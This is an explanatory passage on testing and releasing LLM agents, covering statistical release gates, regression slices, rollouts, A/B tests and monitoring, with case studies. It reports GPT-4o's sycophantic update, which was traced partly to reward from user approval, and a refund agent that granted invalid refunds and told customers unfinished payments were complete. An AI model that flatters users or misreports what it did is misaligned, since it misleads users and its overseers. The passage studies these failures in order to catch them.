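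Blocking any version that scores lower than the current one would be too strict. Suppose two versions are equally good but get different results on 10% of the tasks, with each version doing better on half of those tasks on average. The new version will score lower about 45% of the time by chance.

The shop can instead agree on the largest loss it would tolerate. At the pilot's pace, a margin of 3 points would mean up to 42 more failures every two weeks, and a margin of 5 points up to 70. The gate then admits a version only if

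d̄ − 1.645 × SE > −margin

where d̄ is the new version's lead and SE is its standard error. Under this rule, a version that is worse by exactly the margin gets through only about 5% of the time. The next table shows how often an equally good version gets through.

| Tasks | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38% | 72% |
| 400 | 60% | 94% |
| 800 | 85% | over 99% |

With 200 tasks, the 3-point margin is impractical because the gate would block most harmless changes. The shop can write more tasks, run each one several times or accept the 5-point margin. The shop could also block only versions that are clearly worse, but with 200 tasks that gate would still pass a version that is 3 points worse about 60% of the time.

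Small losses can add up. If each of five releases is 2 points worse than the one before, the agent ends up 10 points worse, even though every release stayed within the margin. So the shop should also compare each new version with an older one that it keeps as a fixed reference.

### Losses that an average hides

The new prompt makes the agent friendlier, and it also grants more refunds. These are its (invented) results on the 200 tasks:

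| What the agent should do | Tasks | Current version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the refund | 120 | 104 (87%) | 115 (96%) |
| Refuse | 45 | 34 (76%) | 27 (60%) |
| Pass the case to staff | 35 | 26 (74%) | 26 (74%) |
| All tasks | 200 | 164 (82%) | 168 (84%) |

The overall score rises by 2 points even though the agent gets much worse at refusing, so a gate based only on that score would allow the release of a version that gives away money.

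*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) found this kind of uneven change when comparing five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. The models used four different prompts to label online comments and discussions from the software site GitHub as toxic or non-toxic. In 87.9% of the cases where a model update raised overall accuracy, at least one previously correct answer became wrong. Across all updates, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong.

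Given these figures, blocking a release whenever any single answer gets worse is unworkable. But overall accuracy is too coarse to use instead. Only 41 of the 1,000 online comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt.

Ma and colleagues therefore argue for testing groups of similar inputs, which they call slices, and failing a test only when a group's score changes by more than a set amount. On the GitHub discussions, 90% of the newly wrong answers concerned toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the dataset. Severe toxicity and toxicity about politics were also overrepresented among these errors. Much of this was more than random flipping, since the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs for 63.8% of the newly wrong answers.

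The study covers one simple task and models that are now very old, so its percentages don't predict what a current update will do. The GitHub set was also small, with 74 toxic discussions, and it was already labelled by type, whereas most teams have to create their own groups.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) automate this step for a coding agent in *CASPER*. Their program reads the logs of the old version's attempts at 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and calculates ten measures of how the agent worked, such as how much of its effort went into testing. It then searches for groups of 5 to 19 tasks on which the agent behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. Muse and colleagues used these groups to examine two model changes and two prompt changes.

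| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting a solution | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls in place of text commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, the overall score rose while some groups got worse. The second prompt change raised the score by almost 25 points, but a fifth of the groups declined.

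The counts probably overstate the real losses, because Muse and colleagues count any rise in failures, even one more failed task. The program also builds many groups entirely from tasks the old version solved. Such a group can only stay level or get worse, so rerunning the old version would probably make some groups appear to decline.

CASPER can also reduce the number of test runs. It tries one to four tasks from each group on the new version, then ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. Its ranking scored 8% to 34% better than a random order with one task per group, and 37% to 46% better with four, on a measure of how early the declining groups appear in the list. Running four tasks from each of 52 groups takes 208 runs instead of 500. The shop doesn't need CASPER, because it can run all 200 of its tasks and already knows which kinds of request matter.

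The gate needs to allow for chance in each group. Among the 45 refusal tasks, nine that used to pass now fail, and two that used to fail now pass. If the two versions were equally good, a split this bad or worse would occur about 3% of the time. The chance of seeing one in at least one group would be about 10% with three groups and nearly 50% with 20. The shop therefore chooses a few groups in advance. When one falls this far, the gate holds the release until the engineers have rerun that group with several trials per task.

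### Two gates in practice

There is little published evidence on how well release gates work. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one gate for an assistant that answers questions about marketing data. The gate ran 38 times over four weeks while the assistant was still in internal testing. The gate's set of test questions grew from 59 to 133. The table shows its five measures.

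| Measure | Required | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept the context | At least 90% | 100% every time |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers that cited evidence where needed | At least 80% | 50–100% |

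The gate admits a version that meets all five requirements. It rejects a version if any measure falls below 70% of its target, and holds it for human review if the shortfall is smaller. In the first two runs, the gate admitted 36 versions, held none and rejected two. Both rejected versions had completed all their tasks but cited evidence in only half of the answers that needed it, so a gate based on task success alone would have admitted them.

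The safety results show a weakness of thresholds. The safety score was exactly 97.0% in 18 of the first 20 runs, which is consistent with the same test failing every time. A 95% threshold can never force anyone to fix a single fault like that. If the failing test was the request for a secret access key, refusing should have been a rule that the assistant may never break.

Maiorano also checked the gate's verdicts on 60 individual test cases, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed the same replies without seeing the verdicts. It agreed with the gate on 38 cases, compared with about 35 expected by chance, for a kappa of only 0.13.

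Much of the disagreement between the gate and the judge was because they checked different things. The gate failed 16 cases for slowness and four for faults such as sending the question to the wrong part of the system. The judge was given only the text of the replies, and it accepted 13 of these 20. It also rejected nine of the 40 cases that the gate passed, for problems such as invented product features, cut-off replies and the wrong language.

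Maiorano concludes that the two methods complement each other. That is reasonable for the slow replies, but the nine rejections may also mean that the gate was missing serious faults. Two people who read the same 60 cases agreed with the gate hardly better than the judge did (kappas of 0.17 and 0). Their agreement with each other was only fair (kappa of 0.36), so neither person's verdicts are a reliable standard.

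The study has a single author and covers one system, used only inside one company. It can't show how often the gate was wrong, because nobody independently established which of the 38 versions were fit for release. Both rejections came at the start and for the same reason, so four of the five measures never blocked a release.

A better way to test a gate is to plant known faults and see whether it catches them. In the readiness harness study, Maiorano made two faulty prompts for a model that sorts support tickets. One lacked key safety instructions, and the other biased where the model sent tickets. The gate compared each with the normal prompt on 60 customer-service tickets and 60 IT tickets, and blocked both faulty prompts on both sets.

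Two of these were easy, since policy compliance fell from over 90% to zero when the safety instructions were missing. The biased prompt reduced compliance from 96.7% to 88.3% on the customer-service tickets, but only from 93.3% to 91.5% on the IT tickets. The drop on the IT tickets was about one ticket, and the success rate also fell by about two tickets. A gate that blocks a version over differences this small may also block many harmless ones. Maiorano does not report testing the gate on harmless changes, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

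An ordinary revision of the same prompt also reduced compliance by about 8 points on both sets of tickets, roughly as much as the biased prompt did on the customer-service tickets. Maiorano doesn't report a gate decision for that revision, although gates are meant to check this kind of change.

The shop can test its own gate for both false alarms and missed faults. The engineers submit the current version 20 times without changing it and count how often the gate blocks it. Then they submit versions with planted faults, such as an outdated refund policy or a missing instruction to refer claims for broken goods over $100 to staff. They should include some mild faults, because almost any gate will catch an agent that ignores the whole policy.

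The code that makes the decision needs software tests too. The pseudocode published with the marketing case study rejects a version if any measure falls below 70% of its target, apparently including response time. Taken literally, it would reject a version for replying in eight seconds instead of fifteen. The gate in the study admitted such versions, so its real code must have handled response time correctly. A test with made-up results for a fast, accurate version would catch the mistake.

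### The requirement in EU law

For some systems, the law will require developers to set such criteria in advance. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before putting them on the market or into service. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The article doesn't set figures, so each provider has to choose its own and be able to justify them.

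This requirement doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and education, and August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The amendment left the risk-management duties for the Annex III areas unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the changes as mostly cosmetic and says they only provided more time.

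Refunds for ordinary purchases aren't among the uses in Annex III, so the testing requirement would probably not cover the shop's agent even after 2027. A company that used a similar agent to screen job applicants would have to comply. If the shop sells to customers in the EU, a separate rule has required it since 2 August 2026 to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system.

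## Watching the release in use, and two failures that earlier checks missed

The engineers correct the friendlier prompt so that the agent refuses invalid requests as reliably as before, and the new version passes the release gate. It may still fail in use, because customers will send requests unlike any task in the eval. The shop can release the version to a few customers first, compare it with the old version in an A/B test, monitor live conversations and collect feedback. These methods catch different faults, but all of them expose some customers to the new version before anyone knows how good it is.

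### Gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, a team gives a new version to a small share of its users and raises the share in stages if nothing goes wrong. The shop handles about 100 conversations a day (all its numbers are invented, as before). If the new version made a serious mistake in 2% of them, a full release would affect about two customers a day. A release to only 10% of customers would affect one every five days on average.

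Both releases need 149 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one mistake, which takes a day and a half at full traffic or 15 days at 10%. The smaller release limits the harm while the team works out what has gone wrong. If three days pass between the first mistake and the rollback, the full release harms about six more customers, and the 10% release harms fewer than one on average.

If the shop expanded the release after two days at 10%, it would have seen only 20 conversations, with a 33% chance that at least one contained the mistake. A business this small might do better starting at 50% and waiting three days.

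### A/B tests

An A/B test assigns customers at random to the old or the new version and compares the two groups. The shop could count how many customers write again about the same order within a week, since that suggests the agent didn't solve the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

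conversations. The two groups together take 22 days, plus a week to see whether the last customers write again. If the new version really is that much worse, about 55 extra customers will have had to write twice. A rise from 20% to 21% would take about 17 months to detect.

Anthropic warns that A/B tests take days or weeks. *Thoughts on Evals*, a post by Raindrop, which sells monitoring for agents, says teams get answers in hours. Both can be right, because the time depends on traffic and on the size of the change to be detected. O'Reilly's *Evals are not all you need* describes a support bot with 5,000 conversations a day. That bot would need less than half a day to collect enough conversations to detect the 5-point rise, and about ten days for the 1-point rise.

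An A/B test can detect a change only in what the team chose to measure. It also doesn't identify the cause, so the shop's engineers would still have to read transcripts to learn why more customers were writing again.

### Monitoring and feedback

Even if O'Reilly's bot succeeds 95% of the time, it fails 250 customers a day, and its makers can't review every conversation to find the failures. To narrow the search, the shop runs quick, exact checks on everything, such as whether any order has been refunded more than the customer paid. It sends only a sample of conversations to a judge model or a person.

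Live conversations have no reference solution, and samples are noisy. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise teams to calculate a confidence interval for each live measure and investigate when its lower end falls below their threshold. Suppose the shop wants at least 90% of replies to be correct, and a reviewer approves 94 of 100. The 95% interval runs from about 87% to 97%, so the shop should review more conversations, though this doesn't prove anything is wrong.

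Most monitoring records a failure after it has reached the customer. A guardrail is a check that runs before the reply goes out and can stop it. For instance, the harness could hold back any message that contains another customer's address. A guardrail has to be fast because it delays every reply, and rarely wrong because every false alarm blocks a good one.

Users can report faults that nobody thought to check for, but their reports are selective, as the earlier comparison of complaints about refusals and overpayments showed. Ratings have the further problem that they measure whether the customer liked the result, so a customer who gets a refund on day 45 will probably press the thumbs-up button.

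| Method | What it can detect | Time at the shop's traffic | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rollout | Noticeable faults that affect a few per cent of conversations | 15 days at 10% for the fault described above | Only the early group meets the fault |
| A/B test | A change in a chosen measure | 22 days plus a week for a 5-point rise in repeat messages | Half the customers may get a worse version throughout |
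| Monitoring | Faults that a check or a reviewer can recognise | Minutes for exact checks, days for sampled reviews | Usually at least one customer meets each fault |
| User feedback | Unexpected faults that customers notice and dislike | Hours, or never | Customers find the faults for the shop |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treats this as a possible safety problem, partly because many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

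OpenAI had run offline evals on the update, which use prepared tasks and no live users. They covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evals that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version.

Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, though, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no eval in the launch process measured sycophancy.

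OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the unease of a few testers and completed the rollout on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although the rollout was gradual, it reached everyone within a day, before OpenAI had recognised the fault.

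### How approval can reward the fault

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If training combines the two signals as

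reward = w × main signal + (1 − w) × approval

then with w = 0.7 the honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.66. With w = 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. (These numbers are invented, and the real training used more signals.) Nobody has to want a flattering model for this to happen. It is enough to give approval a little more weight, which seems reasonable when a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

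The A/B test used similar evidence, including thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between two replies and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test, so the good A/B result was weak evidence against sycophancy. A separate eval could present the same bad plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the model rates it higher when it is the user's.

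OpenAI also concluded that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. The update changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evals to its launch process. It also said it would consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. It planned an optional early test phase for some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it had expected users to notice little difference.

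Giving testers more influence will probably delay some harmless updates. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier versions that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved this time. A team can test such an impression before deciding whether to release. If the shop's head of customer service finds a new version "off", the engineers can collect the conversations that gave that impression, run the old version on the same requests, and ask a second person to compare the replies without knowing which version produced them.

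### Three faults in Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 came from three changes that Anthropic made over six weeks. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Reports began in early March. At first, Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and neither its evals nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems.

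**Users minded a small loss of intelligence more than Anthropic did.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal evals had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort. Anthropic explained the trade-off in a message inside the product.

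The evals had detected the loss, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that they measured it wrongly, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

Anthropic had made the effort setting easier to see, yet most users had stayed on medium, the default. Many people never change a default, so this was weak evidence that users were satisfied with it. Asking them to choose between faster and better work on their own tasks would have given better evidence.

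**A bug that appeared only after a long pause.** Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then keep all new reasoning. Instead, it kept discarding everything except the latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because Claude Code could no longer reuse stored input.

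The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole program) and use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only after a long pause, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

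A software test could catch this bug, but only if it ran long enough after the pause. Suppose each turn produces one block of reasoning. On the second turn after the pause, the faulty program still sends the first turn's reasoning, because that is the latest block. On the third turn, it drops that block. A test should therefore move the clock forward by an hour, take three turns and check that the third request includes the reasoning from the first two.

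Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This suggests that better review could have helped, although Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

**The usual evals missed a problem with one instruction.** On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with a new line in the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions.

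During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't report the eval's size or an uncertainty interval. When a team runs many evals, a score on one of them may drop 3% by chance, but a drop in both models makes that less likely.

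Anthropic responded differently to the three faults. More of its staff will use the exact public version, and it will give its automated reviewer more of the surrounding code. It will run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to the prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also get a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which a version stays in limited use so that slow or rare faults have time to appear.

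### What the checks found

The table compares the results. A dash means that the company's account doesn't describe that check for that change.

| Check | GPT-4o update | Lower default effort | Caching bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evals before release | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | – | No regressions |
| Code review and software tests | – | – | Passed | – |
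| Testers and staff | Some testers felt something was off | – | Not caught | Several weeks of internal testing found no problem |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like it | – | – | – |
| Live use | Problem clear within three days of the first release | Users said the agent felt less intelligent | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition | Contributed to the complaints about quality |
| Later investigation | No launch eval had covered the fault | Users preferred higher intelligence by default | Reasoning discarded on every turn | One eval in a broader set fell by 3% |
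| Time from first release to correction | About five days | 34 days | 15 days | 4 days |

We can't tell from these cases how often evals and tests miss faults, because companies rarely publish accounts of the faults their checks stopped. Suppose a company's checks stop 95 harmful changes in a year and miss five, and the company writes about two of those five. Readers would see two failures and none of the 95 successes. Faults that nobody noticed after release also go unreported. Both accounts come from the company that made the mistake, which chose what to disclose.

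### Whether small teams need formal evals

Some developers have argued that product teams can rely on their own use of the product instead of evals, and Claude Code's early success became part of that argument. In an early interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*, the engineer Boris Cherny said that the agent finds code with ordinary search commands instead of a prepared index, and called this approach much better than the alternatives. When asked which benchmark had shown this, Cherny mentioned some internal ones but described the evidence as "mostly vibes".

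Cherny was talking about one design decision, so the remark doesn't show that the product had no evals. Anthropic's Claude Code team began by making fast changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. The team later added evals, first for narrow things such as concise replies and file edits, then for more complex behaviour such as making code needlessly elaborate.

The early method suited Anthropic's team, which was unusual because its engineers were skilled users of the kind of product they were building and used it every day. According to Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), product manager Cat Wu said that the team's internal feedback channel received a message every five minutes. The shop's engineers lack this advantage because they don't return kettles every day. The show notes for *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*,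 a Lenny's Podcast episode with Husain and Shankar, call the "you don't need evals" position misleading and say that using your own product isn't enough for most AI products.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Wu said that new Claude Code features go to employees first and are released only if enough of those employees keep using them. Wu also described large sets of internal and external evals, including new ones for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of a task's five parts to ask whether to continue. Even so, Wu didn't claim to be completely confident that a change to the prompt would improve the product.

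hacktrace founded AgentOps, a startup that raised money to sell formal evals, but argues in *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't* that most teams need logs, quality assurance and good taste instead. hacktrace also argues that bought scores for "correctness" or "toxicity" can't replace knowing what your own product should do. A developer at a voice company told hacktrace that customers tell the company when its AI performs badly, and that staff usually notice the limits before then.

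But hacktrace also describes a project that used language models to imitate people answering a survey about new products. To evaluate it, the founder proposes giving the same survey to people and models and testing statistically whether their answers differ. This needs no special software, but it is an application eval under the definition used here. The objection is mostly to generic metrics and the companies that sell them, and gives little reason to stop measuring.

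People also disagree about whether evals or live experiments deserve more effort. Li and Goyal (2025) argue in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI* that teams should use evals wherever possible, because evals let them compare dozens of versions without waiting weeks for results from users. They would keep A/B tests for questions such as how users react to a slower model. The newsletter Ben's Bites, in *any model in your cli*, lists Ankur Goyal, head of the eval company Braintrust, and Ben Hylak, Raindrop's CTO, among the people who wrote about the question.

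Raindrop replies to Goyal that an eval set is a list of problems the team already knows about. Raindrop would keep roughly 100 cases as a basic check, release the new version to a small sample of users and watch what happens. Developers once tested software heavily because they shipped it on discs and might take years to correct a bug, but they can now fix a web service in minutes.

That argument works best when a repair undoes the harm. OpenAI's rollback took a day and couldn't undo the advice people had already received. The shop can correct its code quickly after an address leak, but the stranger has still seen the address. Raindrop's example of sending 1% of users to a new model also depends on having many users, and at the shop 1% is one conversation a day.

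Everyone here sells something related to their advice: Raindrop sells monitoring, Braintrust sells eval software, and Husain and Shankar teach a course on evals. None of these pieces compares similar teams with and without formal evals, so the evidence is mostly experience and argument. Their practical advice differs less than their headlines. Raindrop says it couldn't change its own product safely without evals, and Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing evals before building a feature, because teams can't predict what will break. Anthropic, however, recommends writing evals first for planned capabilities.

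A small team can start by having one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, which is close to what Husain and Shankar consider the minimum. If a fault affects 2% of conversations, 50 outputs have a 64% chance of including at least one example. This review may be enough for a tool that suggests blog post titles, because the writer sees every suggestion and can ignore a bad one. The refund agent acts on its own, and overpaid customers are unlikely to complain, so the shop needs its eval and software tests even though it is small.

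### Turning a live failure into tests

Six weeks after the release, a customer complains that a $35 refund for a leaking blender never arrived, although the agent had confirmed it. The engineers find that the payment service now returns a new status, "pending", for some requests. The harness treated every response except an error as a success, so it reported to the model that the refund had gone through. The bank later rejected the payment.

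To stop the harm, the engineers first make the harness send every pending payment to a member of staff. They then search the payment records for similar cases and find 23 customers who were promised refunds that never arrived, only two of whom had complained. The shop pays all 23.

Next, the engineers reproduce the failure. *AI Evals* describes N−1 testing, in which a team gives the agent a real conversation up to just before the mistake and lets it write the next message. Husain and Shankar also advise looking for the simplest case that still fails. Here, a single request with a pending payment is enough to reproduce the failure, without the blender or the rest of the conversation.

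The part of the fault in the harness becomes a software test with a recorded reply:

```
test "a pending payment is not reported as a success":
    shop = fresh_copy()
    shop.payment_service = always_returns("pending")
    shop.model = recorded([refund(order 8140, 35),
                           end_conversation()])
    shop.run("My blender leaks")
    assert shop.tool_results[0].status == "pending"
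```

The engineers first run the test on the old harness to confirm that it fails, since a test that passes there wouldn't detect this fault. Then they correct the harness and run the test again.

The test can't show what the agent will tell the customer, so the engineers also write an eval task with a live model and the same pending payment. A trial passes only if the agent tells the customer that the payment isn't complete yet. In three of the first ten trials, the agent still says the money has been paid. The engineers add a sentence about pending payments to the prompt, and the agent then passes all ten trials, as the shop requires before moving a task into the regression suite.

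They also add a nightly monitoring check that compares the refunds the agent has announced with the payment records. It should catch false announcements with other causes, such as a payment that the bank accepts and later returns.

Larger teams follow similar routines. Willison reports that when code changes cause an incident in Claude Code, the team adds those changes to an eval for its automated reviewer. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript turned real users' video projects into tasks it can replay, and how signs of user dissatisfaction guide further development. When the model changes, Descript gets results on quality, cost and speed in under six hours.

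If the shop added only failures, its eval would become a list of known problems, which Raindrop warns against, so the engineers also add a few randomly chosen conversations each month, including ones that went well. Between larger reviews, the head of customer service reads 20 transcripts a week. Half are unusual, such as very long conversations or ones where the customer had to ask again. The other half are chosen at random, in case the next fault occurs in a conversation that looks like an ordinary refund.
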